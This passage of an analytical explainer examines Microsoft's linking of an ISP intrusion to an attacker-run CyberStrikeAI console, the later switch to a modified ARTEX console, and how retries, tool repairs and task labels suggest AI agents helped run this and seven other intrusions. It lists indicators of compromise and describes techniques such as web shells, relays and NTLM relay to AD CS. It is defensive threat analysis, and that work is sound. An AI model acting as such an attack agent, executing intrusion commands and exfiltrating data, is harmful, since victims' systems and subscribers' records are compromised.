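3. Microsoft concluded that this "links the operation to a threat actor-controlled CyberStrikeAI instance". An instance is one installed copy of the software.

Steps 1 and 2 are observations, and step 3 is a reasonable inference from them, because an ISP's web servers have no ordinary reason to exchange traffic with an outside machine that runs an attack platform. Microsoft describes a threat actor whom defenders had to cut off, and the coverage doesn't mention a penetration test ordered by the ISP, which would be the main innocent explanation for the traffic.

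### The address and the domain

The address and the domain are probably one match rather than two. The internet's directory system translates a domain name into a numerical address, so anyone who opened internet-money[.]xyz while it pointed to 2.26.80[.]51 would have reached the same server and seen the same page.

Faisal writes that the compromised machines communicated with both the address and the domain. The Hacker News reports communication only with the address, so Microsoft may have found the domain by researching the server rather than in the ISP's records.

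The second step helps establish whether strangers shared the server. Web-hosting companies often put many customers' sites on one address, and the server selects the site to show by the domain name in each request. On such a server, the ISP's machines could have been communicating with one customer while the console belonged to another. However, a visitor who enters only the numerical address of a shared server usually gets a default page or an error. Here the numerical address also served the console, which suggests that whoever ran the console had the server to themselves.

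### Other tools on the same server

A server can run many programs at one address, each on its own port, so the ISP's machines may have connected to a program other than the console. Microsoft seems to regard the traffic as contact with the console, since the passage Decipher quotes measures the intrusion from "the first recovered console contact". But the coverage gives no port numbers and doesn't describe the content of the traffic, so readers can't tell whether the machines reached CyberStrikeAI itself or only the server where Microsoft found it.

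Attackers often keep several tools on one server. The operator could have used CyberStrikeAI to look for weaknesses and then sent commands to the ISP from an ordinary remote-control program on the same machine, or could have tried CyberStrikeAI once and left it running. The console match would be the same in either case.

CyberStrikeAI's web shell and command-and-control functions fit what happened at the ISP. Someone who already had CyberStrikeAI on the server would have had little need for a second tool to do those jobs. But older attack tools can also do them, so the fit is only modest support for the link.

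Faisal reports that Microsoft says the evidence does not establish a continuous, end-to-end command-and-control session. Some commands may therefore have reached the ISP by another route, even if CyberStrikeAI handled most of them. A full record of the commands sent from the console and the results returned to it would settle the question.

Even a complete record of the session might not show whether a person or the agents chose the commands, since both can work from the same console. Microsoft therefore links the intrusion only to the CyberStrikeAI instance.

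### When the console was visible

A console match, like Team Cymru's banner matches, is good evidence only for the date somebody saw the console. The coverage gives no date for Microsoft's observation. ThreatRoundup writes that the address served the console "at the time", but that phrase is the outlet's own summary and could mean the same hour or the same month.

The date is especially important because this operator has since changed the software on the server. An investigator who first opened the page after the change would have found Hounded, the modified ARTEX console, and might have linked the ISP intrusion to ARTEX instead. Likewise, if Microsoft first saw the CyberStrikeAI console two weeks after the intrusion, the operator may have been running something else during the intrusion.

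A long gap seems unlikely because investigators normally look up a suspicious address soon after they find it, and they can consult stored internet scans from earlier dates. Microsoft's phrase "console contact" also suggests it believed the console was there during the intrusion. Still, a dated scan from the day of the attack would be much better evidence than either point.

### Control of the instance

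Microsoft calls the instance "threat actor-controlled", which does not necessarily mean that the attacker installed it or paid for the server. Attackers sometimes take over other people's machines, and a penetration tester's poorly protected console would be useful to them. If the attacker had taken over such a console, the server's rental records would lead to the tester.

The later change to Hounded makes this less likely. Someone who replaces the main program on a server and keeps using the server appears to have lasting control of it, and a legitimate owner would probably have noticed. The change doesn't show how many people had the console's password. A group could have shared the console, or its owner could have briefly lent it to someone else.

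### The other published indicators

ThreatRoundup lists two more indicators of compromise that Microsoft published for the ISP case. Neither The Hacker News nor Decipher bases any claims on them.

| Indicator | Type | Reported role |
|---|---|---|
| 2.26.80[.]51 | Server address | Communicated with the compromised machines and served the console |
| internet-money[.]xyz | Domain | Associated with that address and served the console |
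| 78.47.123[.]137 | Server address | None given in the coverage |
| 9c70b61a4c0da2dd6d8c998a52c7b60c9d4005e2e36e658e94af9f18fb4f13f1 | SHA-256 file hash | Identifies a PHP web shell |

The role of the address 78.47.123[.]137 is not stated. It could have been a place to download tools, a destination for stolen data or a second command server, and each would mean something different to a defender who found it in old records. The address is still worth searching for, but without a stated role it adds no evidence for the link with CyberStrikeAI.

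The hash is more specific. The SHA-256 calculation turns a file's contents into a 64-character string, and changing a single letter of the file changes the string completely. A defender who finds a file with this hash almost certainly has an exact copy of the web shell from the ISP case.

How much a second copy of the web shell would reveal about the intruder depends on where the file came from. If the intruder downloaded it from a public collection, hundreds of unrelated attackers may have the same file. If CyberStrikeAI or the intruder wrote it for this attack, perhaps with its own password, a second copy would be good evidence of a connection. The file's origin is unclear from the coverage, as is the reason there is one hash for three servers. The intruder may have uploaded the same file to all three, or Microsoft may have published only one of several hashes.

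### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, helps to show how much the console match can prove. In its simplest form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence turns up under one explanation than under the other. If it turns up equally often under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

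**All the figures in this example are invented.** In a hypothetical set of 10,000 intrusions roughly like the one at the ISP, the intruder used CyberStrikeAI in 100 cases and other tools in the remaining 9,900. Agents chose most of the commands in 50 of the CyberStrikeAI cases, and a person chose most of them in the other 50. In all 10,000 cases, an investigator looks up the server that the victim's machines communicated with.

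| Invented case | Number of intrusions | Console found |
|---|---|---|
| CyberStrikeAI, agents chose the commands | 50 | 40 |
| CyberStrikeAI, a person chose the commands | 50 | 38 |
| Other tools | 9,900 | 1 |

The investigator misses some real consoles because their operators hid them. The single match among the 9,900 is an accident that could have happened, for example, because the address passed to a new customer before the investigator looked.

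The investigator finds 79 consoles, 78 of which belong to intruders who used CyberStrikeAI. A match therefore raises the probability that a given intrusion involved CyberStrikeAI from 1% to nearly 99%, which almost rules out coincidence. The likelihood ratio is about 7,700, because a console turns up in 78% of the CyberStrikeAI cases and in only about 0.01% of the others.

The match is much weaker evidence about who chose the commands. Of the 78 real matches, agents chose the commands in 40 and a person did in 38. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 76%, or about 1.05, so the chance that agents were choosing rises from 50% to about 51%. The small difference comes from assuming that people who work by hand hide their consoles slightly more often, which may be wrong.

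The 51% mostly reflects the example's initial even split. If agents had chosen the commands in 90 of the 100 CyberStrikeAI cases, the answer after a match would have been about 90%. Anyone who reads the console match as proof that agents ran the attack is relying on a prior belief about how people use CyberStrikeAI.

The match is still some evidence that AI chose the commands. Agents using CyberStrikeAI chose the commands in only 0.5% of all 10,000 invented intrusions, but in 51% of the 79 with a match. The console makes AI involvement a serious possibility where there might otherwise have been little reason to suspect it. To be much more certain, an investigator needs to look for behavior that is more common in agents than in people, or the reverse, such as quick corrections after failures. If a certain pattern of corrections were three times as common when agents were choosing the commands,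 finding it would raise the 51% to about 76%.

A match is weaker evidence when the server is observed late. If the investigator waited six months and accidental matches rose from one to 20 as addresses changed hands, only 78 of 98 matches, or about 80%, would be real. The example also leaves out operators who had CyberStrikeAI on the server but attacked with something else. If there were many, a console match would be less informative than these figures suggest.

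### The change to Hounded

The Hacker News reported on 2 December that the operator had replaced the CyberStrikeAI console "over the past month" with a modified version of ARTEX called Hounded. The new console was on the same infrastructure. The change therefore came in November or at the very start of December, after ARTEX's developer removed the original project from GitHub on 8 October.

The claim that the same operator made the change assumes that the same customer still controlled the server. A new customer could have taken over 2.26.80[.]51 and installed ARTEX by chance, but that would be a remarkable coincidence within a month. It would be almost impossible if internet-money[.]xyz also led to Hounded, because a new customer would not receive the old customer's domain. The coverage refers only to the same infrastructure and doesn't mention the domain.

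The operator's reason for switching is unknown. ThreatBook's withdrawal of the free version of CyberStrikeAI on 26 November may have prompted the change, but the operator may already have switched by then. The change does not look like an attempt to hide after the ISP's defenders cut off access, because the operator kept the same address. The operator may have preferred ARTEX, which was spreading quickly at the time.

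A company that finds 2.26.80[.]51 in its records has evidence of contact with this operator's server. Because the platform on the server changed, the company also needs the date of the contact to know which one was probably running at the time. A connection from late November could involve Hounded, even though Microsoft published the address in a post about CyberStrikeAI.

It would also help to know who made Hounded. If the operator modified ARTEX privately, another server with a Hounded console would probably belong to the same person or group, or someone close to them. But the operator may have downloaded Hounded ready-made, and anyone else could have done the same. Modified versions are common. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that ReversingLabs, a security company, analysed 184 operators' builds from 11 forks of ARTEX.

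According to ThreatRoundup, Microsoft cautioned that the appearance of Hounded does not by itself link the ISP operation to other ARTEX activity. A shared server connects the ISP intrusion to the Hounded console. Hounded's only connection to VAPOR PANDA's campaign, for example, would be that both used ARTEX, as a great many people did.

### The count of ARTEX consoles

The Hacker News, linking to a post by the security company Intezer, reports that researchers found 8,427 exposed ARTEX consoles between 1 June and 24 November 2026. They searched stored scans from Validin, an internet-scanning service, for ARTEX's favicon, the icon a browser shows on a page's tab. Every build, including an English translation and renamed forks such as ScopeWeaver and ARTEX-Pro, comes with the same favicon. This search can find consoles that a search for the name "ARTEX" would miss, unless the operator has changed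 the icon.

Of the 8,427 consoles, 7,596 first appeared after the developer removed the project from GitHub. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal. Someone posted the English translation on the day of the removal, and by 24 November it had more than 6,900 forks, so copies of ARTEX were easy to find that month.

These numbers make a shared tool very weak evidence of a shared operator. If each operator ran ten consoles (another invented figure), there would be about 840 operators, and two consoles picked at random would have roughly one chance in 900 of belonging to the same one. An investigator trying to connect two attacks would need much more than the presence of ARTEX in both, such as a common server, a common password or the same unusual modification.

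The number of operators could be much lower than the number of consoles. The researchers counted addresses, so they counted a console twice if it moved to a new server. Many consoles also belong to researchers and to red teams, which simulate attacks to test an organisation's defences. But the scans could not detect consoles that their operators had hidden. If only one console in ten belonged to an attacker, attackers would still have more than 800 consoles.

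The median ARTEX console stayed reachable for eight days, and 1,458 consoles, about 17%, lasted 30 days or more. The median may be too low, because about 4,200 consoles were online in the last week of the data and many of those will have stayed online after the data ended. Even so, a list of ARTEX addresses goes out of date quickly. The operator in the ISP case kept one address, 2.26.80[.]51, through a change of platform, so it is a more useful indicator than most, at least for searching older records.

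*ARTEX: Agentic Asbestos* (2026), published on 5 November by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports a lower figure of 1,465 hosts running exposed copies of ARTEX. The two counts don't necessarily conflict. The 8,427 is a total for almost six months and includes consoles that had already disappeared. It also runs to a later date, by which time thousands more had appeared. Both counts are far too high for the use of ARTEX to point to one group.

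Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), published on 25 November, before its report on the ISP, lists Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon among the groups that used ARTEX. In Microsoft's naming system, "Typhoon" marks groups it links to China and "Sleet" those it links to North Korea, while "Storm" with a number is a temporary label for activity it has not fully identified. An investigator who treated ARTEX as one group's signature would have merged operators that Microsoft tracks separately and associates with different countries.

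## The retries and corrections that suggested AI assistance

The console shows which platform the operator had, but the evidence that AI took part in the intrusion comes mostly from what the intruder did when something went wrong. The Hacker News reports that the intruder would receive a result, change an account, service name, port, packet setting or route, and try again. Microsoft sorts this behaviour into six areas.

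| Area | What the intruder found | What the intruder did next |
|---|---|---|
| Database access | Logins failed | Tried other accounts, service names and routing settings |
| Data collection | The schema and record counts showed where subscriber details were | Joined the details across related records |
| Internal discovery | A parser misread some of the text | Repaired it to handle capital letters, spacing and more than one address |
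| Tool development | A program for probing databases failed | Changed its packet handling, timeout and output limits |
| Spread to peers | Test requests revealed an upload handler | Uploaded web shells through it and reused the route on other servers |
| Routing | Direct connections to an outside server failed | Set up a relay on a peer server with different network access |

Data collection is weak evidence of AI assistance. The coverage reports no failure there, and anyone exploring an unfamiliar database would probably start with its structure and then narrow the search. The search for an upload handler is also weak evidence, because ordinary scanners send test requests until one gets a useful response. The other four areas are stronger evidence because each involves a correction after something failed.

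Fixing the parser, the code that picks particular items out of text, is a good example of a small correction. Suppose the parser looks for lines such as "HOST=db1" in configuration files, and one file has "host = db1, db2". The parser misses the line because of the lowercase letters and spaces, and even if it found the line, it might take only one of the two servers. Someone has to notice that a server is missing from the results, look at the original text and rewrite the code.

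It would help to know whether each change to the failed logins addressed the previous error. An Oracle login needs an account, a password and a service name, which identifies a database on the server. Suppose an intruder has five accounts with their passwords and four possible service names. A simple script would try all 20 combinations in order. But Oracle rejects an unknown service name before it checks any password, so an intruder who reads the errors can find the right service name first and then test the remaining accounts, in at most eight attempts. The coverage mentions repeated changes but doesn't include the errors or the order of the attempts, so either method could have produced them.

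### The Oracle listener probe

Decipher gives the most detailed example, which concerns Oracle listeners. A listener is the program on a database server that waits for connections and passes each one to the right database. The intruder had a probe, a small program that sends a listener a message and examines the reply. After a failed attempt, the probe's packet offset went from 26 to 28 bytes and its timeout from six to eight seconds.

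An offset is the position in a message where a program starts reading or writing. For example, a program that needs the number from "PORT=1521" has to skip five characters and read the next four. If it skips only three, it gets "T=15", which is useless. The timeout is how long the probe waits for a reply before giving up.

An agent could have made this correction by reading its own program's output. It would run the probe, get an error or an unreadable reply, and write a new version with a different offset and a longer timeout. Security software on the compromised server might record two programs, one soon after the other, that differed only in those two numbers.

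A skilled person could leave the same record. Programmers who work with network messages often get an offset wrong, and waiting longer is an obvious response to a slow server. The person would only have to change two numbers in the probe and run it again. A script could also make these changes without reading anything. Both numbers went up by two, as they would if a loop added two to each setting after every failure.

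The later attempts would help distinguish these explanations. If the next values were 30 bytes and ten seconds, a loop would be likely. If the offset stayed at 28 and the intruder then fixed something else, the intruder had probably understood the reply. The coverage doesn't include the next values, the result of the second attempt, or the time between the first two attempts.

The intruder had already queried subscriber records with the application's own helper code, so it is also unclear why the intruder needed the probe. The intruder may have wanted to reach other databases, or the same one from another server. The corrections to the probe may therefore have come after the first seven minutes, in which case they wouldn't explain how the intruder reached the subscriber records so quickly.

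### Speed

According to Nexo Causal, one sign of AI use that Microsoft cited was how quickly the intruder changed accounts and service names after failed logins. Such speed is easy to measure in endpoint telemetry, but the published timings cover whole stages of the intrusion rather than single corrections, and the coverage does not give the number of commands.

Command rates are available for some ARTEX cases. Huntress, a security company that monitors its customers' machines, reports more than 270 commands in an hour in *ARTEX Intrusions*, or about one every 13 seconds. That is nearly seven times the 40 commands an hour that CrowdStrike gave as typical of intruders working by hand. A person could keep up that pace for a while by pasting commands from a prepared list, but would struggle to read every result.

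The delay between a failure and the next attempt is more useful when we also know how much the intruder changed. A person can change two numbers in ten seconds, but typing 2,000 characters of code would take nearly seven minutes at 60 words a minute, a fairly good typing speed. If a rewritten parser of that length appeared 30 seconds after the old one failed, the intruder did not type it by hand in that time, but could have pasted it from a chatbot or had a second version ready.

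Before Microsoft published the ISP case, it already believed that AI had given attackers an advantage in speed and scale, as Coker (2026) reported on 2 October in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*. If so, a fast intrusion is more likely to involve AI now than it was a few years ago. But analysts who label an intrusion AI-assisted because it was fast can't then use it as evidence that AI makes attackers faster, because that reasoning would be circular.

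### Parallel work

The overlap between data collection, spread to peers and relay setup is weak evidence by itself, since a small team can divide the same work. The Hacker News also reports that the intruder reused discovery results across tasks, which may be more useful evidence. If one task found a server's address and another used it a few seconds later, the two were probably sharing a record of findings, because two people would normally need longer to tell each other.

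One person with two windows open could still handle both lines of work, because they would already know everything found in either one. The number of simultaneous tasks therefore matters. A person can perhaps follow two or three at once, but not ten that all need new decisions. The published accounts describe only three kinds of work that overlapped.

### Repairs to tools

The repairs are the best behavioural evidence, but they aren't conclusive. A fixed script can retry a login with the next password on a list, but it usually can't fix its own parser, because an author who foresaw the problem would have written the parser correctly. The repairs therefore make it likely that someone or something was reading results and writing code during the intrusion. That would rule out a fully prepared script, but a person, an agent, or a person with an AI assistant could still have done this.

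The mistakes may be slight evidence of AI assistance. Public tools for testing Oracle listeners have existed for years, and an experienced intruder would normally bring one that worked. A wrong offset suggests that the code was new. Language models write new code very quickly, so an agent has less reason to look for an existing tool. But the intruder had checked the server's restrictions and libraries, and a person who found that a favourite tool wouldn't run there might well write a replacement too.

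The intruder also built a custom client for network management, the monitoring and control of equipment such as routers. Before using it on real equipment, the intruder tested it against a simulated reply on the same machine. This is good programming practice, and coding agents often work this way. A person in the middle of a break-in might think the test a waste of time, but a careful one would have a reason to run it, since somebody might notice faulty messages sent to the ISP's equipment.

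None of the coverage reports how often people and AI agents make corrections like these, so there is no basis for calculating how strongly they suggest AI assistance. Microsoft's analysts have presumably seen many intrusions of both kinds, so their judgement deserves some weight. But they also knew about the CyberStrikeAI console. If the same corrections had come from a server with no AI platform on it, an analyst could reasonably have attributed them to a competent programmer in a hurry.

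### Microsoft's signs of AI in March 2026

In March 2026, Microsoft published a long report on how attackers were using AI, and it relied on different signs. It looked mainly at the style of the code. In a sample of OtterCookie, malware used by a North Korean group that Microsoft calls Coral Sleet, it found green check marks for successful requests, red crosses for errors and chatty comments. One read "For now, we will just report that manual start is needed". Microsoft also told defenders to look for:

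- long, generic names that restate what a piece of code obviously does
- code split into more layers and reusable parts than it needs
- different names for the same kind of thing in different places.

Stylistic features such as emojis and comments can suggest that a model wrote a program, but not when. A person could have asked a chatbot for the program a month before the attack and run it by hand. An attacker can also ask the model to leave those features out. A correction made in response to an error on the victim's server has to happen during the attack, so it is stronger evidence of what AI did there.

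The coverage of the ISP case mentions no such marks in the web shells or scripts. This is weak evidence against AI involvement, because reporters may have left them out, and compiling the native executables would have removed any comments.

The March report also described how attackers used AI after breaking in, and much of it resembles the ISP intrusion. Attackers used AI to interpret error messages from failed attempts, adapt tools to a victim's systems, and turn broad aims into database queries that located sensitive records. According to Microsoft, people did the work and used AI as "an on-demand research assistant". When attackers spread from machine to machine, Microsoft wrote, AI sped up decisions and troubleshooting "rather than automating movement itself".

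An intruder could therefore have made most of the corrections seen at the ISP by consulting a chatbot, as Microsoft had described nine months earlier. The corrections are evidence of AI assistance in this broad sense, but weaker evidence that agents were running tools and choosing the next step themselves.

In March, Microsoft discussed agentic AI separately, defining it as systems that pursue objectives over time by planning steps, using tools, evaluating the outcome and adapting "without continuous human prompting". It had seen attackers experiment with such systems but had "not yet observed large-scale use", which it attributed largely to problems with reliability and operational constraints.

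By November, Microsoft's position had changed. Its *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth secrets, credentials that let one application act inside another service. The attackers' agents then used the compromised applications to act further inside the victims' organisations. A day later, Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reported that Storm-3358, a financially motivated group, had been using ARTEX against financial organisations since October.

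Microsoft wrote plainly that agents took the actions in the ARTEX case, which involved OAuth secrets. Less than a month later, it did not write this about the ISP intrusion. This suggests that Microsoft had better evidence about the agents in the ARTEX case, though the difference could also be only in the wording.

### Assistance and autonomy

According to ThreatRoundup, Microsoft assessed that AI assistance accelerated the cycle of failing and trying again in the ISP case, but warned that the evidence does not establish full autonomy. The description attached to Maniath and Jasmin's post also refers to AI-assisted attacks that "accelerated Linux server intrusions". Nexo Causal says only that AI *may* have accelerated the adjustments. All the accounts agree on the warning about autonomy.

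Microsoft leaves open how much of the intrusion a person directed. AI could have sped up the attack by correcting a few programs while a person made every important decision, or it could have run nearly everything from a single instruction.

The claim about speed is also hard to prove, because nobody knows how long the same intruder would have taken without AI. Kaspersky could at least compare what the attackers it studied did manually with what came later, but the coverage of the ISP case describes no manual phase.

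Decipher goes further than Microsoft when it writes that the operation "autonomously configured a peer server as an internal relay". To set up the relay, someone or something had to notice that direct connections were failing, decide to send the traffic through another server, find one with suitable access and configure it. A person might have told an agent to use another server in one short instruction and left the rest to it. Using one compromised machine to reach the outside from another is also a standard technique that penetration testers learn early, and an experienced one could do it by hand within minutes. The time the setup took is consistent with an agent acting alone, an agent following such an instruction or a person working by hand.

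Even Decipher's more cautious version, in which a human may have guided the operation, assumes that software chose the individual steps. Decipher writes that "the agent" changed the offset and timeout in the Oracle probe, while Antipov attributes similar corrections to the operators. Both relied on Microsoft's post, and Microsoft's quoted statements refer only to "the operation", which could mean the agent or the operators.

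Decipher says that CyberStrikeAI's agents can revise packet offsets, timeouts or encoding and retry. The intruder's changes to an offset and a timeout fit that description. But Decipher doesn't give a source for the description, and its examples may come from the ISP case itself. If they do, the match adds no evidence. A description written before the intrusion, such as one in the platform's own documentation, would be better evidence.

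Under Microsoft's March definition, the intrusion could have been agentic without being fully autonomous, because the definition excludes only *continuous* human prompting. An operator who gave an instruction every 20 minutes would still have been using agentic AI. Much of the disagreement between the reports may come from treating "agentic" and "autonomous" as equivalent.

### Records that would settle the question

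Nexo Causal writes that endpoint telemetry is what allows investigators to separate automated activity from human intervention. It can do this in extreme cases, such as a long rewrite that appears within seconds. In the ordinary range, where a correction takes between ten seconds and a few minutes, a person and an agent can look the same. Investigators would need records from the other side:

- **Agent logs.** CyberStrikeAI's own records of the run would be the best evidence, if the operator kept them.
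- **Prompts.** The operator's instructions would show which steps a person ordered. The company that provides the language model may also have copies, but an operator who runs a model privately leaves none there.
- **Model traffic.** If the attacker's server contacted a model provider a few seconds before each corrected command reached the ISP, a model was very probably involved. The timing would not show whether a person approved each command first.

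The coverage reports none of these for the ISP case, and doesn't name the model. Investigators have had them in other cases, as with CrowdStrike's transcripts. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) also uses an operator's leaked logs to describe an attack from both the attacker's and the victim's side. Comparisons like that could show which traces on a victim's machines come from an agent's choices. Huntress also found "intent IDs" that had leaked from ARTEX into victims' records. These appear to be the framework's labels for what an agent was trying to do, and would be far more direct evidence than a changed timeout.

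With good records, investigators can measure AI's share of the work. TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in a significant evolution in offensive capability* reports on an attacker who targeted nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The security company Gambit found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, generated and executed roughly 75% of the remote commands. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* adds that the attacker wrote 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands in 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt. A person was still stepping in very often, so the 75% figure alone would give a misleading idea of the attacker's part.

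Even complete logs may not show how much the attacker needed the AI's help. Claims Journal (2026) carries a Reuters report on a hacker who gave terse commands to the agent in Cursor, an AI programming tool. After finding a vulnerable machine in one company's network, the agent recommended a well-known malicious tool and rated the chance of success as very high. Reuters had the exchanges but could not establish how far the agent had made the break-ins possible, because a hacker with some experience might have picked the same tool without it.

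## The seven other intrusions

Microsoft's post also covers seven more intrusions, which Microsoft grouped with the ISP case because the intruders behaved in similar ways. ThreatRoundup lists the victims:

- a university
- a business school
- a retailer
- a government body
- a national railway operator
- a company that handles both telecommunications and payments
- a shared hosting provider, which runs many customers' websites on the same servers

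Industrial Cyber Brief's *Microsoft links AI-driven attacks to ISP and rail provider intrusions* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of an article in The Register, gives the same list. None of the coverage names the organisations or gives dates for the attacks.

Microsoft claims less about these seven intrusions than about the ISP. According to ThreatRoundup, Microsoft can't tie them to a single console, operator or campaign, and they are not confirmed CyberStrikeAI cases. Geller calls them "likely AI-enabled", so even the use of AI is unconfirmed.

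### Entry points and targets

The intruders got in through several kinds of web software. ThreatRoundup names WebLogic, Oracle's server for Java applications, and Talend, which companies use to move and combine data. Other intrusions started from applications built with PHP or with the JavaScript web tools Node.js and Next.js. ThreatRoundup doesn't match these entry points, or the targets below, to particular victims.

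Some of the activity targeted identity systems, which control who can log in to what. ThreatRoundup mentions an NTLM relay aimed at AD CS. NTLM is an old method of logging in to Windows machines, and AD CS is a Windows service that issues digital certificates. In a relay, an intruder passes one machine's login to another service, which accepts it as genuine. An intruder who obtains a certificate this way may be able to log in as someone else, even after that person changes their password.

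Intruders also requested credentials for cloud roles. A role is a set of permissions, and a cloud machine can often request temporary credentials for the role its owner assigned to it. Anyone who controls the machine can request the same credentials.

The gift-card queries probably took place at the retailer, although a payments company might also hold gift-card records. Stolen gift cards are easy to turn into money because anyone with the code can usually spend the balance.

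This variety is weak evidence of how many operators there were. An agent with a broad instruction to find passwords and valuable data will do different things on a retailer's server and on a university's. One operator who attacked any vulnerable website could have produced this mix of victims, and so could seven operators working independently.

### Task identifiers

The intruders named their task identifiers the same way across the intrusions. These are short labels that show which piece of work a command or result belongs to. The coverage includes no examples, but an invented one might be "t07-dbread-02", for the second attempt at the seventh task, reading a database.

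A platform that runs several agents at once needs labels like these to return each result to the agent that requested it. A person typing one command at a time has little use for them. The labels therefore suggest that software was managing a list of tasks, which fast corrections alone do not suggest.

A label's format can come from the platform's code, and then every copy of the platform will produce the same format unless somebody changes it. It can also come from the language model. If a platform tells a model to label its work without specifying a format, the model may tend to use the same one, so two different platforms using that model could leave matching labels. Many attackers use the same models, as the FBI found with DeepSeek's Flash models and ARTEX.

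Matching labels can indicate that intrusions used the same software or model, but they don't identify the operator. For example, the six groups that Microsoft named as users of ARTEX could all leave the same labels without any contact with one another. Operators may not know that the labels are there.

The coverage mentions only a shared way of naming. Consecutive task numbers, or a project name that the operator had typed in, would be more informative. For example, if the tasks at one victim ran from 1 to 340 and those at another began at 341 the next day, a single installation would probably have produced both sets.

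Microsoft could compare the labels with CyberStrikeAI's code, since copies were still online after ThreatBook withdrew the free version. The coverage doesn't mention any such comparison. It is also unclear whether the ISP intruder left such labels. ThreatRoundup writes that Microsoft saw "the same habits" in the seven other cases, which suggests that the ISP case shared at least some of the features. If it shared the labels, they would indirectly link the seven cases to CyberStrikeAI, which Microsoft did find in the ISP intrusion.

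### Command style

The intrusions also involved shell commands, or text instructions to an operating system, written in a similar style. The coverage doesn't describe the style in detail, but Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026) shows what investigators look for. The attackers in that case worked on Windows servers, whereas Microsoft's post is about Linux, so Symantec's retailer is probably not the one on Microsoft's list.

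On 22 September, the attackers were still working by hand. Their commands averaged about 45 characters and contained typing errors such as "pwoershell", and they ran the same blocked program five times in about 20 minutes. The next day they submitted around 50 scripts in roughly two hours. The median script was more than 500 characters long, and none contained a typing error.

Each new script combined several checks, printed a heading above each result, handled errors and limited its output. Symantec says these features are common in code written by language models. They also suit an intruder using a web shell, who has to read results through a narrow text channel. Unrelated attackers who use language models and web shells could therefore end up with similar commands.

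Symantec could not identify the model. The comments in the scripts disappeared for a few days and came back in a different style, so the attackers may have used more than one model. If they did, an investigator who sorted attacks by style might have mistaken this intrusion for the work of two operators.

Symantec also found connections with two earlier intrusions, one at a securities firm in July and one at another organisation in August. It linked them by the attackers' infrastructure and the files that loaded their malware. For example, the August attackers had used the same staging server. Neither intrusion showed any sign of AI, so a search for AI-written commands would have missed both.

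### Fast corrections

The third shared feature was a fast cycle of attempts, failures and corrections. It is the least useful of the three for grouping intrusions, because agent platforms are generally built to work this way. The Oracle probe at the ISP was one such correction, but nothing about it is specific to one platform.

In Symantec's case, submissions were at least seven seconds apart, with pauses of two to eight minutes before changes of strategy. Symantec concluded, with moderate confidence, that a person was copying results into an AI tool and pasting its next command into the web shell. The coverage of Microsoft's seven cases gives no timings, so readers can't check whether any followed the same pattern. The task labels make a platform more likely, but a person could have pasted those in too if a chatbot had written them into its scripts.

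### How many operators there could be

Microsoft may have found the seven intrusions by searching for the features they share. The coverage doesn't explain how Microsoft chose them, but the detection advice that ThreatRoundup derives from Microsoft's post includes searching for web applications that start labelled batches of shell commands. Any intrusion found this way would have labelled commands, so the resemblance would come partly from the search. It would then be weaker evidence of a connection than if Microsoft had linked the cases some other way and noticed the labels afterwards.

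The number of people using the software affects how likely it is that the same operator carried out more than one of the seven intrusions. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 500 equally active operators run software that leaves the same labels, and Microsoft finds seven of their intrusions at random. The chance that seven different operators were responsible is about 96%. With only 20 operators, that chance would fall to about 31%, so at least two of the intrusions would probably be the work of the same operator. But the chance that one operator carried out all seven would be only one in 64 million.

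Real operators are not equally active, so a very busy one could account for several of the seven intrusions. The number of attackers using AI is also unknown, but it doesn't seem to be small. Symantec alone investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks between May and its November report, most of them in September.

Microsoft did not name the group or groups behind the seven intrusions. It names a group when it believes the evidence is good enough. In *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), it named both the tool, ARTEX, and the group, Storm-0940, behind an attack involving ConnectWise, which makes software for managing customers' computers.

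### The missing server evidence

In the ISP case, Microsoft could look up the outside server and find a CyberStrikeAI console there. The coverage reports no such finding for any of the seven other intrusions.

| | ISP intrusion | Seven other intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Outside server | 2.26.80[.]51 | None reported |
| Platform on that server | CyberStrikeAI | None reported |
| Behaviour | Repeated corrections after failures | Repeated corrections, with similar task labels and command style |
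| Microsoft's conclusion | Linked to an attacker-controlled CyberStrikeAI instance | Similar to one another, but not tied to one console, operator or campaign |

The intruders could have used CyberStrikeAI even where no console was found, since operators can hide their consoles and the victims' records may be incomplete.

Some of the intruders sent out data in a way that may also have made their servers harder to find. ThreatRoundup reports uploads to webhooks, which are web addresses that accept data from other programs, and to ntfy, a service for sending notifications to phones and computers. Many people use such services for ordinary work. A victim's records would show a connection to the service, but not necessarily the address from which the intruder later collected the data.

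These uploads could still connect two cases. A webhook's address often contains a long code that belongs to one user, and an ntfy message goes to a named topic. If data from the retailer and the university had gone to the same webhook, that would be much stronger evidence of a common operator than matching command style. The coverage reports no such match. The indicators of compromise that ThreatRoundup lists are all from the ISP case, so another organisation can't use them to check whether it belongs with the seven.

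### Why eight CyberStrikeAI attacks is the wrong count

Microsoft linked one intrusion to CyberStrikeAI and described seven others that probably involved AI. Some or all of the seven may also have involved CyberStrikeAI, but this is unconfirmed. It is also unconfirmed whether the eight intrusions were part of one campaign or the work of separate attackers.

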